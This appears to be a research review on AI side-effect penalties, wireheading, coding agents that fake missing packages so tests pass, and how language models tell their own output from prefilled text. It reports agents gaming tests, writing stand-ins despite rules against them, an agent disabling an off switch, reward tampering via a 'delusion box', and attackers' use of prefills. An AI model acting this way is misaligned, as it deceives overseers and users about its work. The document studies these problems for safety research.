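R(s; z) is 1 if the agent can reach z from s and 0 if it can't. In a discounted version, R also shrinks as the number of steps needed to reach z grows. A world with two vases, each intact or broken, has four states. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all four. After breaking one vase it can reach two, for a penalty of ½, and after breaking both it can reach only one, for a penalty of ¾. A cruder measure, which checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives a penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking the other.

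The baseline can be the starting state, the state that would exist if the agent had never acted, or the state that would exist if it had not acted on the latest step. Krakovna and colleagues built two small worlds to show how these baselines differ.

In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person, who eats it when it arrives. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can take the dish off the belt on the way. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can't reach any state that contains it. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is therefore penalized when the person eats the sushi, and it avoids the penalty by taking the dish away. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior interference. If the baseline is inaction, the person also eats the sushi in the baseline, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal.

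In the other world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every step on which the vase is intact but would have been broken in the baseline. If the vase would have broken at step 4 of a 20-step episode, the agent loses 16 points by keeping it safe and ends with 34. If the agent collects the 50 points, puts the vase back and lets it break two steps late, it ends with 48. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

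When the baseline is inaction from the latest step, the agent can't reduce its penalty by putting the vase back, because it is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change.

| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away | Keeps the vase safe |
| Inaction from the start | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase, then puts it back to break |
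| Inaction from the latest step | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase safe |

These results are for discounted relative reachability. When the penalty counted only irreversible losses, the agent with the inaction-from-the-start baseline also kept the vase safe, because taking it off the belt incurred no penalty. The worlds show that a design can go wrong, but not how often it would go wrong elsewhere.

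Penalizing only lost options had a drawback in another world, where an off switch could end the episode before the agent reached its goal. With inaction from the start as the baseline, the agent disabled the switch under this penalty, but usually left it alone when the penalty also counted gained options.

A single-step comparison also misses delayed effects, such as a vase breaking after the agent drops it from a tall building. Krakovna and colleagues therefore have the agent simulate doing nothing from then on, once after its action and once after the null action. Wilkins and Stathis later suggested the same extension for measuring effects.

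### When doing nothing causes a crash

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the stepwise baseline. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing crashes and spills the coffee in the car, so an agent that spills it while driving safely gets no penalty. They suggest "following the road" as a better baseline, but such a default is hard to define without knowing the task. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't necessarily help, because an agent may take over a car that is already moving, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They call the choice of a safe baseline for continuous control an open problem.

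One alternative, proposed by Kosoy and described in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), is to let the agent hand each decision to a human and compare its performance with that of an agent that always does so. In the car, the human would drive on and the coffee would stay in the cup. Whoever chooses the default can abuse that choice. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risks of agents' actions, fixes the default by contract beforehand, so that an operator can't see the price and then pick the default that makes it lowest.

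The stepwise baseline also fails in an everyday example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). An agent leaves a house to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the baseline compares each action with doing nothing, which would also let the vase break, so the agent gets no further penalty for leaving the door open. Closing the door also offsets an effect of the agent's earlier action, but here the owner wants the agent to do it.

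The 2020 paper therefore goes back to using inaction from the start as the baseline, and prevents the bad kind of offsetting by changing the task reward. Instead of rewarding the agent once for taking the vase off the belt, the designers reward it on every step that the vase is intact. If these rewards outweigh the penalty, putting the vase back lowers the agent's score. This change replaces a reward for the agent's own act with a reward for a state of the world.

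Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no finished state to reward, and that an agent still rewarded after it finishes has a reason to stop people from switching it off. They prefer to use a causal graph to work out which states follow from completing the task. The agent could then undo the steps it took, such as opening a door, without undoing the result, such as moving a vase to safety.

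The 2020 paper also replaces the penalty with a reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks, and uses the baseline to filter out tasks that would have become impossible anyway. To test formally for interference, it sets the task reward to zero and checks whether any behaviour earns more of the future-task reward than the baseline behaviour does. If so, the agent has a reason to interfere. In the sushi world, an agent without the filter took the dish in every episode, and one with the filter never did. When a neural network estimated the future rewards, the agent without the filter took the dish an average of 0.64 times per episode, compared with 0.05 for the agent with it.

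The proof that the filter removes the incentive covers only worlds without chance. If a person walks into a room on 10% of days and knocks over a vase, the agent should let that happen on those days and avoid breaking the vase on the others, so it has to know what would have happened on each particular day. A simulator can replay the same chance events, but the paper leaves open how to do this anywhere else. Lindner and colleagues warn that comparing with one exact alternative would discourage every action in a chaotic world, where even walking across a room eventually changes the weather. They favour comparing the probabilities of outcomes, which averages over chance events but doesn't show what would have happened on a particular day.

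*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction because the agent is then penalized only once for each action and never for staying still. Side-effect penalties can also work on language models. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents asked one another for favours, some of which could harm an absent team. A penalty for the harm cut the share of these risky favours that did damage from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%.

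### Warming the thermometer

A penalty for breaking a vase works only if the agent's reward depends on the vase itself, but often the reward depends on what a sensor reports. Suppose a robot earns a point whenever the thermometer in a room reads 20 degrees. It can earn the point by running the heater or by holding the thermometer in its warm gripper.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study an extreme version of this choice. They place a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses, which the agent can program to change its observations however it likes. An agent that learns from reward will set the box to show the maximum reward, 1, on every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and r the average reward it would earn without using it. Using the box earns at least P on average. Not using it earns at most Pr + (1 −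 P), because the agent can earn no more than 1 if the box doesn't exist. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

P > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent gives it up once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would also use the box. An agent whose goal is a certain pattern of observations would use it to produce that pattern, and one that tries to predict its observations would use it to make them trivially predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use it consistently, because it would learn little about the world from the output of its own program. The agents are idealised and have unlimited computing power, and some of the arguments are informal.

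The robot with the thermometer may know that its gripper caused the reading. Its forward model predicts the rise, and a comparator would correctly label it as self-caused. But the reward depends only on the reading, so the robot is rewarded anyway, and a better forward model helps it raise the reading more reliably.

Rewarding the robot only for exafferent readings wouldn't help either, because the rise in the reading is also reafferent when the robot runs the heater. The heater changes the reading by warming the room, while the gripper warms only the thermometer. The goal must therefore refer to the temperature of the room, and the robot must treat the reading as evidence about it. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 5% chance that the room has reached 20 degrees. A reading of 20 would normally raise this a lot. After the robot has warmed the thermometer, though, the reading would be 20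 even in a cold room, so the probability stays at 5% and warming the thermometer adds almost nothing to the robot's expected reward. With this goal, knowing what caused the reading does prevent the robot from fooling itself.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends goals of this type, defined in terms of the agent's model of the world. It notes that the model must be accurate, since an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself when it tries to dry its hair. Likewise, a robot that hasn't learned that its gripper is warm would believe that the room had heated up.

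### Agents that supply their own evidence

Programmers use automatic tests much as the robot's designers use the thermometer. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) asked AI agents to set up software so that its tests would run and pass. The software needed a package that the agents had no legitimate way to obtain, for example because it was on a company's private server. The tests could pass only if the agent faked something, so the right response was to report that the setup was impossible. The tests passed in all 16 runs with each of two models, Qwen3.5-Plus and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Typically, an agent tried to install the package, failed, and wrote a stand-in for it.

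In a separate comparison, agents faked the package in all 24 runs, whether they were asked to make the tests pass or to report whether the tests passed.

The agents knew where the package came from. In another experiment, with an existing setup program called SetupX, Matter added a rule against writing stand-ins. One agent restated the rule, concluded that it should report a failure, and then wrote the package anyway, describing this as "providing the missing dependency". Such logs record what an agent wrote before acting, but not necessarily why it acted.

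Matter then tried several safeguards on the two models.

| Safeguards | Faked runs out of 16, Qwen3.5-Plus | Faked runs out of 16, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| The tool and a general policy against gaming tests | 16 | 5 |
| The tool and the policy, with a rule against stand-ins | 2 | 0 |
| The tool and an instruction to stop if a package is unavailable, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

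When the agents set up similar software whose packages were available, they always finished and never used the reporting tool, so the safeguards didn't make them give up too easily. The small differences in the table mean little because there were only 16 runs per cell and two impossible tasks.

Matter also tried the last set of safeguards in SetupX, where Qwen3.5-Plus faked the package in 15 of 16 runs without them. With the safeguards, the agent still faked it in 7 runs when it had to write all its actions, including reports, as text in SetupX's own format, but never when it took all its actions through the model's built-in tool calls. In another setup program, Repo2Run, there were still 13 faked runs out of 16 with the safeguards and built-in tool calls. The number fell to zero only after Matter also replaced the program's instructions, which stressed passing the tests, and removed a reminder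 to pass them that followed every step.

Another approach is to keep the test out of the agent's reach. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time when it could stop and ask for human help. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks because they no longer got useful feedback from the tests.

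## How language models tell their own output from inserted text

A coding agent that creates a fake version of a missing package may come across the file later in the same task. If it mistakes the file for one the user supplied, it will treat the fake as evidence that the package exists. Language models constantly face this problem of recognizing their own output, because it returns to them as input, in the same text as users' messages, search results and the contents of files. A model reads the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. A separate program draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then reads the longer text to compute probabilities for the next token.

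Markers in the text show whose turn it is, but anyone who controls the software can insert any text into the model's turn. Developers call this a prefill. Attackers use prefills to make a model appear to have already agreed to a harmful request, and safety researchers use them to test whether a model will continue misbehaviour it did not start. The model has the same problem as an animal or a robot, but it is simpler in one way because each word normally has a single source, and the model only has to classify the word as its own or inserted.

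### A word the model did not choose

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can tell their own output from inserted text. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked it to say the word that came to mind. He then prefilled its answer with a random, unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

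Lindsey then changed the model's activations, the numbers that each of its layers computes as it processes text. To find a pattern of activations that stands for bread, he recorded them as the model was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted their average for the same request with other words in place of "bread". He added this pattern to the model's activations at the original sentence, before the inserted word. This made the model less likely to call the word an accident. In the examples he shows, the model said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it.

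Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. As a control, he added the pattern for an unrelated word, to check that the model wasn't just reacting to any added pattern. Adding the matching pattern after the inserted word, while the model read the question about it, had no similar effect, so the pattern had to be present before the word. Of the nine publicly released Claude models he tested, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the others showed a smaller one.

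The visible words were the same with and without the pattern, so the model must use something it computed when it read the sentence. Lindsey suggests that it checks its earlier "intentions", meaning its predictions of what it would say. But the added pattern may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" would be a sensible answer even if the model had stored no plan to say it. He describes a range of possibilities between rereading the input and recalling a plan, and the experiment doesn't show where the models fall in it.

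### Is this an efference copy?

A standard language model has no record of what it wrote apart from the text itself. Suppose a model writes "bread" in one conversation, and an experimenter inserts "bread" in another that is otherwise identical. The model reads the same text in both, so it computes the same activations and cannot tell which "bread" it wrote. It can only judge how well the word fits what it would have written.

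Bayes' rule shows what the model can infer from this. Let m be the probability the model gave the word, and r the probability that somebody inserting a word would choose it. If insertion is as likely as not, then

P(own | word) = m / (m + r)

Suppose an experimenter picks the inserted word at random from 50 words, so r is 0.02. If the model gave "bread" a probability m of 0.0001, the chance that the word is its own is 0.5%. If the added pattern raises m to 0.5, the chance becomes 96%. The model would then wrongly conclude that it wrote the word, but its reasoning would be sound given the tampered evidence.

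The stored predictions resemble an efference copy in that they exist before the word appears, the model can compare them with the word, and a mismatch suggests an outside cause. Unlike an efference copy, though, they describe what the model was likely to say rather than what it said, and they exist even when somebody else supplied the word. If the program happened to draw an improbable word, the model should tend to treat its own word as inserted.

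*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct identified its own one-sentence summaries with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 when shown them outside the conversation in which it wrote them. The model mostly stopped identifying summaries as its own when their words had been sampled much more randomly than usual.

### Checking the answer against the question

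G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for the comparison itself. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct an open-ended request, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, then asked whether somebody had prefilled the start of its answer. The model usually noticed when they had inserted "Haggis is".

As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each word in a key-value cache and uses them to write later words. The experimenters replaced the cache for the open question with the cache for "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting", and the model stopped reporting the prefill. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict, initially between 0.56 and 0.99, fell below 0.01 in four of the five topics tested and to 0.16 in the fifth. The experimenters also tried the reverse, swapping in the cache for a question about something else when the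 model had freely chosen its topic. The model then wrongly reported a prefill in all eight topics, at least for some timings of the swap.

The swap worked even after the answer was complete, so the model apparently makes the comparison when it has to give a verdict. By contrast, a nervous system that cancels a predicted sensation has to compare as the sensation arrives. G. and Lindsey interpret the cache as holding the model's intended topic. But the swap replaced the whole question, so the result would be the same if the model only checked whether the answer fit the question now in the cache.

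They also found that models react differently to their own text even without being asked who wrote it. A model's entropy measures its uncertainty about the next word. It is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when the model splits its probability evenly between two words. Five models read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had its lowest entropy when reading its own answers. The reduction in entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 in models with around 70 billion parameters and absent in those with around 2 billion. It was also absent in a model that had been trained only to predict text, without the further training that turns such a model into an assistant.

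Part of the explanation is surprise, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the word it then reads. More surprise than expected raises the entropy of the next prediction, and adding the activation pattern for high surprise had the same effect. This mechanism is the closest match to a comparator because it works word by word. But the model's stated verdict doesn't seem to use it. When the experimenters applied only the part of the cache swap that lay within the patterns for surprise and entropy, the verdict did not change, while the rest of the swap reproduced the full effect. A model may therefore react to an inserted passage without being able to report it.

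### Inserted opinions

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues measured both kinds of response in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). They wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the choice the model normally rejected, placing it in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or as a complete earlier reply. Afterwards they asked the model whether anyone had inserted part of its output.

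Claude Opus 4.5 spotted 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged text that nobody had altered. With the most helpful prompting, it spotted 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. However, models that had a warning about prefills before they answered also raised more false alarms. Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual choice without flagging the insertion, or flagged it and went along with it anyway:

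| Where the text was inserted | Flagged it but followed it | Did not flag it but returned to the usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| At the start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| As an earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

Flagging inserted reasoning and returning to the usual choice depend on different clues. Claude models flagged the reasoning much more often when another model had reworded it, but they were not consistently more likely to return to their usual choice. Whether they returned depended mostly on whether the inserted text disagreed with that choice. A model can return to its usual choice just by having a stable preference, without knowing who wrote the text.

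In more realistic tests by Wang and colleagues, models read records of attempts to fix software and said whether they had written them. The tests revealed two misleading clues. One was whether the attempt had succeeded. Some models, notably Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim successful attempts than failed ones. The other was a set of hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally added to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its judgement, and removing them changed the results. A high detection rate can also be misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every attempt, including most of its own successful ones.

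To remove such clues, the researchers replaced single replies in otherwise identical conversations. Opus 4.6 did best of 14 models. Given one original and one replaced reply, it would rate the replaced one as more suspicious about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when models only had to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned a replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

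### Noticing a change without identifying it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. The production models never falsely reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The model in the "bread" experiment had no such warning and mistook the injected pattern for its own intention.

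Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the warned version on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the maximums were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. If the models sensed what the injection was about, their wrong guesses should have been related to it.

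Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. In one test, replacing the model's earlier "Ok" with the concept word raised correct naming by up to 18 percentage points in Qwen, but raised detection by no more than 11. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found that detection and identification rely on partly different circuits. A comparator's residual can likewise show that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

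Some of the apparent detection is only a tendency to say yes. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. Even at one of the better settings, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still consider the effect real, because at the better settings the models reported injected thoughts more often than anything else the researchers asked about.

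### Memory or style?

These experiments suggest that some models use their earlier internal states when those states are available. Often they aren't, because the text comes from another conversation, and the model has to judge from the text alone. This can mislead it badly. In G., the Llama model recognised its usual style rather than remembering what it had written, so it claimed summaries it had written as a librarian with a probability of 0.89, but those it had written as a pirate with a probability of only 0.05.

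A model can also seem to recognise its own text when it is only judging quality. If a model always claims the better of two summaries, and its own is better 70% of the time, it will score 70% on a recognition test without recognising anything. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found much of this behaviour in tests of 13 to 21 models. Models did very well when the other text came from a weaker model and worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. In head-to-head comparisons, the texts that models claimed as their own correlated highly with the texts they preferred.

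Quality did not fully explain the results. In the head-to-head test with both texts in the user's message, 17 of 23 model configurations still did reliably better than chance against a rival of estimated equal strength. But when a model judged a single text in its own turn, the test closest to its ordinary situation, the estimates for equally strong rivals were all within 5 percentage points of chance.

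*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 15 abilities, including self-recognition. The model has to say which of two passages it is more likely to have written, without any memory of writing either, so the test also depends on style. The weakest group of human participants beat the median model by 50.6% on self-awareness, a broader category that includes self-recognition and knowing the limits of one's knowledge. The gap therefore doesn't measure self-recognition alone.

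### When two models share a memory

Some systems let one model read another's key-value cache instead of exchanging messages. Xu (2026), in *Mine or Yours?*, linked two copies of a model this way and gave each private instructions for choosing a delivery service. The first copy had to choose the fastest and the second the most reliable, and only the first copy's instructions mentioned a surcharge on Thursdays.

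After the link, the second copy always gave the correct surcharge, so it had received the information. But when asked which priority it had been assigned at the start, it gave its partner's priority in 49% of answers, with both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. This never happened without the link, or when the partner sent a text message signed with its name. The cache also contained the partner's name, but the cache entries occupied the same positions as the second copy's own entries.

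Placing the partner's cache in front of the receiver's own reduced the errors to 5% in Qwen but only to 43% in Llama. Even in Qwen, the receiver got no better at saying which priority belonged to whom, and it named its partner's priority correctly less often than before. Asking the receiver whether it had foreign memories didn't help either, because it said yes about as often when the link supplied a copy of its own memory.

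### Who changed this file?

In a shared folder, software can keep the record that the model lacks. For example, an agent might set a timeout to 30 seconds and save the file, then find an hour later that the timeout is 60. If the software kept a copy of what the agent saved, comparing it with the current file shows exactly what changed. This is a comparator with a perfect forward model, because a saved file stays the same until something writes to it. A version history such as Git also records the time and account for each change.

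The agent still has to check for changes it didn't make. In *SWE-Touch*, He, Zhao and Liu (2026) had simulated users make edits that conflicted with the task while an agent was working on the code. Some agents kept the conflicting code, and others replaced it without checking the rest of the project or running the right tests. An agent can also lose track of who suggested an idea. In *XYEval* (2026), users gave agents misleading advice, and the agents' use of phrases such as "I think" more than doubled, which suggests that they often presented the advice as their own hypothesis.

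The account name on a change can also be wrong. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which language models made all 2,778 recorded changes. Git listed 2,314 of them (83%) under human accounts, and 1,990 of these did not mention an agent. In the early stages, the agents had run on the developers' own computers and inherited their login details.

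Conversation logs can also label text with the wrong role. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts six reported problems in which a system stored the wrong role, for example by recording a user's messages as the assistant's. A model that reads such a log sees the user's words in its own turn, as if someone had prefilled them.

Better records can prevent some of these errors. *AgentRoom* (2026) makes agents claim a file before they work on it and keeps a message log that nobody can rewrite. *Beyond Memory* (2026) proposes recording both the person and the agent behind each entry, but had not yet tested this with several agents at once. Where records are missing, style can help show which agent made a change. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) trained a classifier on 33,580 proposed code changes to identify which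 of five coding agents had submitted each one. It scored 97.2% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But the classifier only identifies the product, so it can't help an agent tell its own changes from those of another copy of itself.

Even a complete and correct log doesn't establish which change caused a result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, using failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best automatic method found the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that people may also reasonably disagree about the decisive step because they make different assumptions about what the agents should have done.

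Suppose an agent renames a function, a colleague then adds code that uses the old name, and the program fails. The history shows who made each change, and a developer can use it to run a counterfactual test by undoing one change and running the program again. Undoing either change fixes the program, so both were necessary for the failure. Whether the agent should now restore the old name depends on what the colleague wanted. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) leaves to future work the similar question of how an agent can tell edits it should build on from independent work it should leave alone.
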